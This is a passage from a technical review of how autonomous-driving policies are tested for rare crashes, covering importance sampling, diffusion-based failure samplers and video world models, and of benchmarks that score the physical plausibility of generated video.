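For the southern approach, the diffusion sampler produced collisions about 147,000 times as often as natural sampling, while the cross-entropy method found none. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the bell-shaped distribution that their cross-entropy method fits, which cannot represent collisions scattered over many patterns. The failure rate alone is a poor guide, because for the northern approach the cross-entropy method produced collisions more often than the diffusion sampler but captured only about half of their variety.

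The figure of 0.43 for the western approach is the worrying one for estimating a crash rate. A weighted sum counts only the collisions that appear in the samples, so an estimate based on this sampler would probably be too low. Frequent failures can also dominate the training data and cause a sampler to miss rare ones. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained a single sampler for all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north, which are about 500 times as common as those from the south, soon dominated its training data, and the sampler missed the other directions, so they went back to one sampler per direction.

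After testing simple driver models, the truck study tested software developed by Torc Robotics. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1 percent of the random tests. Torc's software had no collisions in 2,000 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule this only shows that its collision rate in this scenario is below about 0.15 percent.

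Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, and diffusion-based sampling in about 3 percent. These figures measure how effectively each method causes crashes, not the truck's collision rate. The stress-testing agent kept repeating a narrow pattern of errors, a problem known as mode collapse. The diffusion sampler's nine collisions were more varied and involved sensor errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planning software.

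Warner and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped sensor error that grows with distance, rather than measuring the noise of a real sensor, and treated it as an upper limit that a sensor has to meet. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it means that even correctly weighted collisions would not give a collision rate for the road. Coverage for the truck cannot be calculated either, because random testing found no collisions to compare with. The methods are therefore hardest to check on systems that crash too rarely for random testing, which are also the systems that need them most.

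### Tilting a model and asking for a percentile

DiffTilt, a method from July 2026, makes the connection between diffusion models and importance sampling explicit. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the behaviour that follows. They then "tilt" its distribution with a score *S*(*x*), which a second network learns to make higher for scenarios closer to failure:

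*m*β(*x*) = *m*(*x*) · exp(*βS*(*x*)) / *Z*

Here *β* sets the strength of the tilt and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one in a million scenarios is a failure, and each failure scores exactly 10 points above every other scenario. With *β* = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a failure by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 2.2 percent of the samples are failures. A tester who knows *Z* can undo the tilt exactly by weighting each sample by *Z*/exp(*βS*(*x*)).

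Tilting the inputs and the behaviour together matters when a failure requires both a rare situation and a rare response. If a dangerous situation has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the fatal response to it also has a probability of 1 in 1,000, searching over situations alone cannot raise the failure rate above 1 in 1,000. DiffTilt can also favour the fatal response. It works only if the score tends to rank failures above other scenarios, and Khandait and colleagues warn that a stronger tilt may also magnify the model's errors. The tilt favours an impossible scenario as much as a realistic one with the same score.

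The researchers use DiffTilt to find a first failure, and they confirm each selected candidate in a trusted simulator. On a benchmark in which five cars must keep a minimum distance from each other, it succeeded in all ten attempts, after an average of 10 to 18 simulator runs. FReaK, an established search tool, needed an average of 110.5. On an automatic-transmission benchmark, FReaK was faster throughout, and DiffTilt never found violations of three of the ten requirements. Two of these concern gear changes, where many different inputs receive the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. DiffTilt did best with a tractor and trailer, although the rare event there was reaching a parking position, not a crash. None of these experiments estimated a failure rate.

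Percentile control, from October 2026, comes closer to describing how often dangerous events occur. Liu and colleagues measure danger by post-encroachment time, the time gap between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another reaching it. For each recorded highway situation, a reference model predicts the distribution of this gap over the next seven seconds. A tester can then request, for example, a 90th-percentile future, which is more dangerous than 90 percent of the plausible continuations. Context matters because a gap of one second or less occurs in 32 percent of recorded clips with three to five vehicles but in 61 percent of those with nine or more.

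The generator met 1,422 of 1,440 requests to within five percentage points. Three generators that received no request came that close only 13 to 16 percent of the time. Correcting the trajectories during generation met 95 percent of the requests by itself, while giving the network the percentile as an input met only 25 percent. A simple rule-based planner driving the ego vehicle braked hard in 12.9 percent of scenarios at the 90th percentile, against 3.1 percent in the recorded traffic. It was hit from behind in 14.6 percent of the 90th-percentile scenarios, but the following cars replayed fixed paths and could not brake, so these collisions are weak evidence of how often the planner would crash.

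A percentile scale could yield a collision rate, because natural futures spread evenly over it. If a policy crashed in a fifth of the futures above the 99.9th percentile and in none below, its collision rate would be 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. But the experiments went no higher than the 90th percentile, and a tolerance of five percentile points is far too coarse at the top of the scale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a percentile is only as accurate as the reference model behind it. They fitted theirs to 9,913 clips, in which an event that occurs in one clip in a million would be expected 0.01 times.

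### The limit set by the model's own distribution

In the importance-sampling formula, *g* cancels out and *m* remains, so with enough runs the estimate approaches the collision rate under the scenario model. That rate equals the real one only if the model produces dangerous scenarios as often as they occur on real roads. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise write that the accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate natural traffic behaviour.

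In the earlier example, the car brakes hard once in 1,000 runs, but a scenario model might make it brake hard only once in 10,000. The policy still crashes in 1 percent of these cases, so its crash rate is 10 in a million on the road and 1 in a million in the model. The tester again forces hard braking in half of the runs, but each of those runs now has a weight of 0.0002. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 1 in a million, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 1.28 in a million. After a million runs, the interval narrows to between 0.97 and 1.03, which makes the tester more confident, but the estimate is still ten times too low.

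If the model never produces an event, the estimated crash rate omits every crash that event would cause. A tester can script the event by hand, and the policy may well crash, but the event has zero probability under the model, so the crash gets zero weight and adds nothing to the estimate. The tester would have to get the event's frequency from another source. This matters for models that learn from driving logs, because the logs contain so few crashes.

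With a video world model, the outcome of each run can also be wrong. If the true crash rate is *p*, the formula from the previous section gives a measured rate of *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the collision recall and *f* is the false collision rate. If *p* is one in a million, a false collision rate of one in a million doubles the measured rate even with perfect recall. Keeping this error below 10 percent requires *f* to be under 1 in 10 million. Confirming that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million collision-free reference cases without one false collision. That is ten times as many cases as it takes to show directly that the policy crashes less than once in a million runs.

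False collisions distort the estimate more under importance sampling. In the braking example, the ordinary runs make up half of the test but nearly all of natural driving, so each has a weight of about 2. One false collision among them would add 2/10,000 to the estimate, or 20 times the true rate. Testers can avoid this by rerunning every apparent crash in a trusted simulator, as in DiffTilt, but this won't reveal crashes that the world model missed.

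### Checking the tail against crash records

Liu and colleagues evaluated their reference model on 11,649 recorded clips of ordinary driving. By the rule of 100 events, a sample of that size is large enough to check a scenario model's frequencies to within 10 percent only for events that occur in at least about 1 in 116 clips. Checking rarer events requires crash records, which cover far more driving than any research dataset.

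One possible way to check the scenario model is to leave out the policy under test, fill the roads with the model's simulated human drivers, and count their crashes per mile. The results could be compared with American figures that Kalra and Paddock give from police and government records: 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that crash rate, about 53 million simulated miles should produce 100 crashes. If they produced only 10, the model would be generating crashes at roughly a tenth of the real rate. Checking deaths to the same precision would take about 9 billion simulated miles, so the tester would need importance sampling for the check as well.

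Many minor crashes are missing from the records. Correcting for this raises the crash figure from 190 to 382 and the injury figure from 77 to 103. Comparing the model with records of all crashes can therefore reveal a tenfold error but could easily miss a twofold one. The national figures also combine every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average, so a highway model should be compared with highway records.

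A matching crash total is weak evidence, since a model that produces too many rear-end collisions and no pedestrian collisions could get the total right by accident. Crashes should be compared separately by type, speed range and severity. Each group then has fewer events, so the comparison requires more simulated miles. Even a good match would validate only the model's simulation of how human drivers interact with other people. O'Kelly and colleagues note that public traffic data do not show how human drivers interact with autonomous vehicles. For example, a driver following a robotaxi may not expect it to brake when it does.

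## Laboratory experiments on whether video models learn physical laws

Testers most need a world model in situations that are rare in its training data. A model that has learned the laws of motion can still predict what happens there, because the laws are the same, but a model that has only learned what recorded motion usually looks like may fail. Researchers can tell these cases apart in simulated worlds with known equations, where they control the training data and can measure errors exactly.

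Their results bear on a dispute about why world models fail. Some researchers blame thin coverage in the training data and expect broader data, including more recordings of unusual events, to remove most faults. Others blame missing physical structure. They argue that a standard video model has no built-in representation of position, speed or force, so it will fail outside its training range unless developers redesign it.

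### Moving balls inside and outside the training range

In the best-known experiment, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models from scratch on three simulated scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along a parabola. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the simulator's.

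In the constant-speed scene, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produces on perfect video. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. But all the extra videos came from the same range of speeds and sizes, so this experiment did not test whether broader data would help.

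Further tests suggested that the models were imitating the nearest training case. When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, a ball that started at medium speed sped up or slowed down to resemble one of those groups. When the gap between the training speeds was narrower, the model reproduced the speeds in between correctly. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. Colour had the most influence on which training case the models imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned every red square into a ball. A driving model with the same bias might turn an unusual vehicle into a common one of the same colour.

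Training on more varied scenes helped much more than training on more videos had. In a second simulator, Kang and colleagues combined four of eight object types in each scene, such as jars, bars and balls, and tested the models on combinations that were missing from training. People judged 67 percent of the videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18 percent with 30 and 10 percent with 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, but the abnormal rate for familiar combinations stayed at 2 to 3 percent, so variety is the more likely cause of the improvement.

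### Evidence against simple copying

Later work has confirmed that models perform worse outside their training range, but it has not supported the idea that they only copy training examples. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained an image model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Accuracy was 96.8 percent for new sizes within that range and 51.5 percent outside it. The model could extrapolate about 4 pixels above the range and 2 below, and at nearly every size outside the range, its circles were closer to the correct size than the nearest training circle was.

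A more serious challenge comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They took six pretrained video models and adapted them to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training only compared generated video with simulated video, and no term in it stated a physical law. One test concerned a subtle effect, that a pendulum takes longer over each swing when it swings wider:

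*T*(θ) ≈ *T*₀(1 + θ²/16)

Here *T*₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. The period grows by 7.1 percent as the largest angle increases from 10 to 60 degrees. This effect made up only 0.74 percent of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced it after receiving two seconds of a true swing. Several models also handled lengths outside the training range, which ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in equivalent length. At 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the length implied by the best model's swing was within 6.3 percent of the true length in the median case. The nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 percent away.

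The same models failed when they received only one frame. With the lamp released from 60 degrees, two of them left it hanging motionless every time, and only one reproduced the longer period, doing so in three of four attempts. A single frame shows position but not speed, so a closed-loop test that starts from one image could produce a physics failure that a few earlier frames would have prevented.

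The most important result for crash tests comes from videos of a block rocking on the floor during an earthquake. The block should abruptly lose some of its rotation speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, this loss was only 31 percent of the correct amount, although the model timed the start of the rocking correctly. The encoder and decoder did not cause this error, because they preserved the impact when the researchers passed the true video through them. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns a swing more easily than an impact because a swing continues throughout the video, while an impact is over almost at once.

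A model may also contain physical information that its videos don't show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained a simple classifier to separate possible from impossible videos using the internal states of video diffusion models. It averaged 81 percent accuracy with the best model's internal states, but 50 percent, no better than chance, with the compressed video that the models take as input. The internal states therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that the model reliably uses it to generate motion. In *Motion Without State* (2026), nine models animated a ball on a hilly track. The ball's speed responded plausibly to the hills from moment to moment, but the separate responses were not consistent with a single physical state. Prompt wording and clip length also strongly affected standard physics scores, so a change in score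 doesn't necessarily mean that the physics changed.

### Warning signals across 210 simulated tasks

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, by Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang, makes the most detailed case for coverage. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 runs and 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, tabletop manipulation, mazes and arcade games. The dataset records every action, and the simulators remain available for new trials. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later.

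The researchers trace each kind of hallucination to a stage of the model. The perceptual kind comes from the encoder and decoder. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. To detect ignored actions, the researchers shuffle the actions between clips. If the prediction error rises by less than about 10 percent, the model is ignoring the actions. Scene-diverging hallucination, such as the Pong ball that jumps back into play, appears over several steps. A rollout counts as divergent if it is no closer to the truth than a video that repeats the last real frame.

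Hansen and Wang then developed three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true future:

- The round-trip residual tests whether a predicted frame survives being turned into a picture and back. If *ẑ* is the predicted latent representation, the signal is the size of *ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*)).
- Flow instability uses the denoising steps. At each step, the model has an estimate of the finished frame, and the signal is how far that estimate still moves during the second half of the steps.
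- Seed variance measures how much the next frame differs when the model generates it several times from the same past and action but with different initial noise.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so the researchers divide them by the typical change between frames. On 9,000 held-out clips, each had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that higher signals went with worse rollouts. The next table compares them with simpler predictors. Each figure is roughly the chance that a faulty case scores higher than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

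| Predictor | Ignored actions | Divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals are useful, but these figures give only limited support to the coverage explanation. The number of training frames, the simplest measure of coverage, predicts almost nothing, though it is crude because a thousand frames of the same movement add little variety. For divergent scenes, the amount of motion alone does about as well as the signals. In a nearly still scene, a model can hardly do better than a video that repeats the last frame. Dividing by a small amount of motion also raises the signals, so part of their success may come from the division.

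Hansen and Wang ran a more direct test by changing the data. In the original training set, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26 percent of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 percent. When they continued training with every task equally likely to be drawn, rollout quality improved by 0.88 decibels, or about 18 percent less squared error. They compared this with the model before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

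Rebalancing did not help on the ten new tasks, where rollouts were still about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. The researchers then collected 50 runs per task and retrained the model on them. Rollouts became 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame after retraining on runs with random actions, and 3.9 decibels better after retraining on human play. When the researchers retrained only the part that predicts motion, rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, so the main obstacle was perceptual. An encoder and decoder trained on far more video reconstructed the new tasks well without any adaptation, which also suggests that the problem was the coverage of the training data.

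When a planner used the model to choose actions, its score depended on the kind of data used to adapt the model. Before adaptation, the planner scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.16 after the model trained on runs in which the robot did nothing, and to 0.23 after it trained on random actions, even though both kinds of data had made the generated video more accurate. Training on expert or human runs instead raised the score to 0.36. Runs that sought out high round-trip residuals raised it to 0.33 without an expert. Each score comes from only 30 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

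### Five world models of Pong

Pong is a convenient test because the outcome depends on a small ball making precise contact with a paddle. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five systems that each learned Pong by training a policy and a world model together. They froze the world models, so that no further training could correct them, and tested them in two ways. First, they let a separate policy trained in the real game play inside each model. Then they trained a new policy from scratch inside each model and measured its score in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

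| World model | Example of a fault with the outside policy | Original policy's real score | New policy's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Ball and paddle interact wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | Ball reverses without cause | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Paddle ignores commands | 18.7 | −21.0 |

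The original policies had produced consistent-looking video in the same models. A world model can therefore seem reliable with the policy it trained alongside but fail when paired with another, as it usually is when developers test a new policy. The scores come from one training run per system, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. The new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of 26 Atari games, depending on the model. That comparison left out DIAMOND, which needed too much compute.

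Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball received too little weight in training because it fills so few pixels. They trained new world models on one fixed recording of 100,000 steps, with and without an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels. For four of the five designs, adding the penalty raised the real-game scores of policies trained inside the models by 5.8 to 12.0 points. The fifth, STORM, did not improve, which makes sense because its main fault was failing to respond to commands. The gains are probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty with the same kind of test. Every policy still lost to the game's built-in opponent on average.

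### Coverage or structure

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change either the data or the model's structure and keep the other fixed. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the model's structure, using the simulator from the 2024 study. They trained a standard video model and their own design on the same videos, with ball speeds between 1 and 4, and tested both at speeds from 0.05 to 6.

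Their design represents each frame by the positions and sizes of visual features. From the first three frames it calculates a speed *v* and an acceleration *a* for each position *s*, and it then repeats three updates:

*a* ← *a* + *f*(*s*, *v*)
*v* ← *v* + *a*
*s* ← *s* + *v*

The network learns only *f*, the change in acceleration, and the rest of the calculation is fixed arithmetic. Averaged over five tasks, the standard model's position error rose from 0.069 inside the training range to 0.369 outside it, while the new design's error rose from 0.044 to 0.057. The new design also had 1/26 as many parameters. When the researchers removed the arithmetic but kept the feature positions, the error outside the range was 0.273.

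This is good evidence that structure matters, since both models had the same coverage. The advantage varies widely between tasks, however:

| Task | Rise in error outside the range, standard model | Rise in error, built-in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.624 | 0.003 |
| Parabola | 0.383 | 0.009 |
| Bouncing | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| Collision, after impact | 0.263 | 0.041 |

A ball at constant speed has no acceleration, and a falling ball has constant acceleration. In both cases *f* should be zero, so the arithmetic the researchers supplied solves the problem almost by itself. In a collision, the network has to learn the sudden change, and the advantage shrinks from about 200-fold to about sixfold. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the standard model was trained for only 10,000 to 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the original study.

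The hanging-lamp experiment shows that a model can extrapolate without such arithmetic. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two smaller models from scratch on the same lamp videos. On ordinary cases, these had about half the error of the best pretrained model, but they extended the swing to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while the pretrained model did so in all 36. When given three lamps, the smaller models merged them into one. Earlier training on varied video is a plausible reason for the difference, which would favour coverage as the explanation, but the pretrained model was also much larger.

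Neither explanation accounts for the Pong result, because the penalty on the ball's pixels did not change the recordings or the models' design. The recordings already included the ball, but without the penalty, training gave little weight to errors in predicting it. The rocking block's impact may have been lost for a similar reason. This suggests that adding crashes to a driving dataset may not be enough if each impact lasts only a few frames and training gives those frames no extra weight.

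On balance, the evidence for broader data coverage is stronger in scenes that developers can record or simulate, because new data fixed failures on unfamiliar tasks without changing the model's design. For speeds and sizes beyond the recorded range, built-in structure has better support, though so far only with simple objects.

### From simple worlds to real sensors

The models trained from scratch in these experiments were small, with at most 456 million parameters. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robot data. The hanging-lamp study used very large pretrained models, and the best of them reproduced the timing of a swing from a photograph of a real lamp. But the lamp videos had a fixed side view and a black background. When models are trained on huge collections of video, researchers often can't tell whether a test situation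 was in the training data, so failures outside the training range are hard to identify.

Performance tends to fall as scenes become more realistic. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. They also did worse when several laws applied in sequence, each acting on the result of the last, as when a car brakes, skids and hits a barrier. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a model that responds to actions and found that its performance outside the training range fell most for deforming objects, particles and machines with many controls. Experiments with rigid balls therefore probably understate how hard it is to predict a real crash or a robot handling cloth.

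Simulated scenes also provide more information than a real camera does. In the 2024 ball experiments, every ball had the same density, so its mass could be inferred from its size. A camera on a car does not show how heavily a truck is loaded, whether the road is icy or what another driver intends to do, so several different futures may be correct. Even in the simple scenes, the outcome sometimes depended on details too small to see. When the widths of a ball and a gap differed by only about a pixel, the model could generate a convincing video in which the ball passed through instead of getting stuck. When a distant pedestrian fills only a few pixels, an error of that size could make a generated video show a near miss instead of a collision.

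## Benchmarks that score the physical plausibility of generated video

For a simulated bouncing ball, equations give an exact answer to compare a generated video with. Ordinary street and kitchen scenes have no such equations, so benchmarks for realistic video need a substitute. Some compare generated videos with a collection of real ones, and others use scores from people or a VLM judge. Others compare each generated video with footage of what really happened next, or measure motion in the generated frames. Each method misses some physical errors, and a model can get nearly full marks on one benchmark and less than half on another.

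### Distances between sets of videos

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, and Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares two sets of videos. A pretrained network turns each image or video into a list of numbers, its features. For the real set and the generated set, the evaluator calculates the average *μ* of the features and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together. The distance is

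|*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same average and the same spread. No generated video needs a matching real one, so the method works even when nobody knows what should have happened.

FID doesn't measure motion, so shuffling the frames of every video would leave it unchanged. It would barely change if a car disappeared smoothly, because the early frames show a normal street with a car and the later ones a normal street without it. FVD responds to motion, but weakly to rare faults. If a fault shifts a video's features by a distance *d* and occurs in a share *s* of the videos, the average shifts by *sd*, and FVD's first term, the squared distance between the real and generated averages, rises by *s*²*d*². A fault in 1 percent of videos therefore adds one ten-thousandth as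 much to this term as the same fault in every video.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DrivingGen*, scored 14 models on 400 driving scenes, half of them from the internet and half from driving datasets that include the ego vehicle's path. Each model continued a front-camera image for 100 frames. Besides calculating FVD, the researchers had a VLM judge check every road user that disappeared. The judge saw the first and last frames in which the road user was visible and the first frame without it, and decided whether the disappearance was normal, for example because a truck had blocked the view. These are some of the results for the internet scenes:

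| Model | FVD | Videos with an abnormal disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 524 | 13% |
| CogVideoX | 621 | 23% |
| Kling 2.1 | 693 | 6% |
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | 801 | 5% |
| VaViM | 1,447 | 2% |

The model with the best FVD made road users vanish in more than twice as many videos as Gen-3 did. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between a better FVD and fewer such videos is −0.42 for the internet scenes and 0.07 for the others, so FVD was not a useful predictor of this fault. The disappearance check can also mislead, since VaViM did best on it but had the worst FVD and the least steady ego motion. Kling 2.1 had the best average rank across all measures in both halves of the benchmark.

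### Human raters and VLM judges

People can recognise a vanishing car or a hand that passes through a cup without seeing a reference video. *VideoPhy* (2024) treats human ratings as reliable but expensive, and uses them to train an automatic rater. On unseen prompts, the rater judged physical common sense 15 points better than Gemini-Pro-Vision-1.5, a general-purpose VLM of the time. *VideoPhy-2* (2025), which focuses on actions, adds a new automatic rater and labels for the physical laws that a video violates. The paper found that models fall well short of following both the prompt and physical common sense.

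*WorldModelBench* (2025) also trains its judge on human annotations. Each of its 350 prompts combines a first image with an instruction. The judge awards up to 3 points for following the instruction, 5 for obeying physical laws and 2 for common sense. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) compares new models with the published scores, and a 2024 version of Kling still scores highest, with 9.10 out of 10. The best new entry, a modified version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano, scores 8.83. On physical laws alone, these two models score 4.81 and 4.82 out of 5, and the weakest model in the comparison scores 3.85. The best models are so close to the maximum that this scale can hardly separate them.

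VLM judges are poor at estimating physical quantities. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs more than 3,300 physics questions about videos, each with a numerical answer. The models' answers often sounded plausible but were numerically wrong, and the models relied more on remembered facts than on the video. A judge with this weakness could easily accept a car that brakes from 108 kilometres an hour to a standstill in 1.5 seconds, which is about twice the deceleration that ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. A car that fades away over several seconds is difficult for a different reason. The last frame with the car and the first frame without it look nearly the same, so comparing them reveals little.

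More specific questions may help the judge. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) has 436 test cases, each with five to seven questions whose correct answers are known in advance, so the judge can check whether a particular event happened instead of giving a general impression.

Crash tests have a more basic limit because a rater without a reference can judge whether a generated future is possible, but not whether it matches what happened. If a real drive ended in a collision and the model generates a convincing near miss, both a person and a VLM could reasonably give the video a perfect score.

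### Comparison with a filmed continuation

Physics-IQ avoids this problem with footage of the real outcome. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) staged 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice under the same conditions, from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second clips. The model receives either the first three seconds or only the final frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds.

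The cameras never moved, so a simple threshold on changes in pixel brightness shows where something is moving. The result is a mask for each frame, and the evaluator compares the generated masks with the filmed ones by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

- **Spatial IoU** merges all the frames and measures whether motion happened in the right places.
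- **Spatiotemporal IoU** compares frame by frame, so it also measures timing.
- **Weighted spatial IoU** takes into account how much motion each place had. A pendulum crosses the same spot repeatedly, a rolling ball only once.
- **Mean squared error (MSE)** compares the pixels directly.

Even a perfect model could not match the film exactly, because two runs of the same experiment differ slightly. The second take shows how large that difference is. In the revised scoring by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, let *v* be the result when the generated video is compared with the first take, and *r* the result when the second take is compared with the first. The score for one video is

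¼ [min(1, *r*/*v*) for MSE + the sum of min(1, *v*/*r*) for the three IoU measures]

A score of 100 percent therefore means that the generated video is as close to the first take as a real repetition is.

This method would detect a rolling ball that vanished, because the motion in the mask would stop too early. It is much less sensitive to what the moving object is. A ball that turned into a cube halfway would leave almost the same mask, and the change would appear mainly in the MSE, where a small object has little effect. A stationary object that faded slowly enough might never cross the motion threshold. The masks also require a fixed camera, so the method cannot score footage from a moving car.

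In the original study, the best model reached 29.5 percent. By June 2026 the top score on the original benchmark was 62.6. The revised version is harder to compare with that figure because both the scoring and the reference videos changed. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* gives these scores for it, partly from the public leaderboard in September 2026:

| Model | From one image | From a video clip |
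|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 30.2 | 38.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, expanded prompts | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| The same, with Physical Registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, choosing one of ten videos | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, expanded prompts | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

Physical Registry, an addition to a video generator, stores a forecast of how the scene will change and keeps it separate from the picture. With it, Cosmos 3 Nano gets 96 percent of the available physics points on WorldModelBench but only 36 to 44 percent on Physics-IQ Verified when it starts from one image. A video can obey every law that the WorldModelBench judge checks and still lose points on Physics-IQ Verified for showing the wrong event, or the right event in the wrong place.

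### Quantities measured from the video

Other benchmarks extract a path from the generated video and compare it with a recorded one. *EWMBench* (2025) does this for robot grippers, and also scores the scene and whether the action matches the instruction. Its public test set has 21 episodes from seven tasks. In the October 2026 comparison, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 0.92 out of 1 for the logic of the action but 0.31 for agreement with the recorded gripper path. Physical Registry raised the path score to 0.38.

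The path score uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one path in time to fit the other as closely as possible. This suits robot tasks, where a correct movement made a little slowly should still score well. In traffic, a car that takes the correct path one second late could have an error close to zero and still miss the collision. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second measure that compares positions at the same moment.

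Some metrics don't require a real recording for comparison. DrivingGen reconstructs the ego vehicle's path from the generated video and lowers the score for abrupt acceleration, sideways force and turning. Another of its scores rewards a steady speed. These measures catch jittery motion in ordinary traffic, but they also penalise a correctly generated crash. A video in which the ego vehicle glides through a stopped truck would score better than one in which it hits the truck and stops, so these measures can favour a fault that makes a policy look safe. CrashTwin is designed for such cases and measures momentum and energy in generated collisions.

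*WorldLens* combines most of these approaches for driving. Its more than 20 measures fall into five groups: the quality of the generated video, 3D reconstruction from it, how well the video follows actions, its use in driving tasks, and human preference. People rate the realism of vehicles and pedestrians separately, so a poorly rendered pedestrian is detectable even when the rest of the scene looks good.

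### Prompts, model updates and tuning

When Rädsch and colleagues audited the 198 test videos of Physics-IQ, they found unclear prompts for 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. Some prompts were wrong. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, although the brush was rotating, not the platform. The team rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the reference videos and changed the scoring. After these changes, 4 of the 15 pairs among six models switched order in the ranking.

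The new prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3 under the original scoring, mainly because the camera moved less. That scoring counts the whole picture as motion when the camera moves, so the original score was a poor measure of the physical plausibility of Sora 2's videos. Wan 2.2's score fell from 35.4 to 33.5. When the researchers tested Sora 2 with the old prompts in October 2025, soon after its release, it scored 42.8. By April 2026, it scored 12.7 with the same prompts. A commercial model's score may therefore apply to a version that customers can no longer use.

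With the expanded prompts in the table above, some of the physical prediction may come from the language model that wrote them, Claude Opus 5. From the first image and the description, it writes out what should happen second by second. For a balloon on a pump, it describes the rubber getting thinner and the hose stiffening as the pressure rises. Rädsch and colleagues want a prompt to state the setup and the trigger without giving away the result. The language model's predictions probably don't explain the whole seven-point gain, since other generation settings also changed, and Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point from a similar expansion of their own prompts.

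Choosing one of ten videos added another two to three points. This is sensible for someone who needs a single good clip, but it hides how often the model goes wrong, which a tester needs to know.

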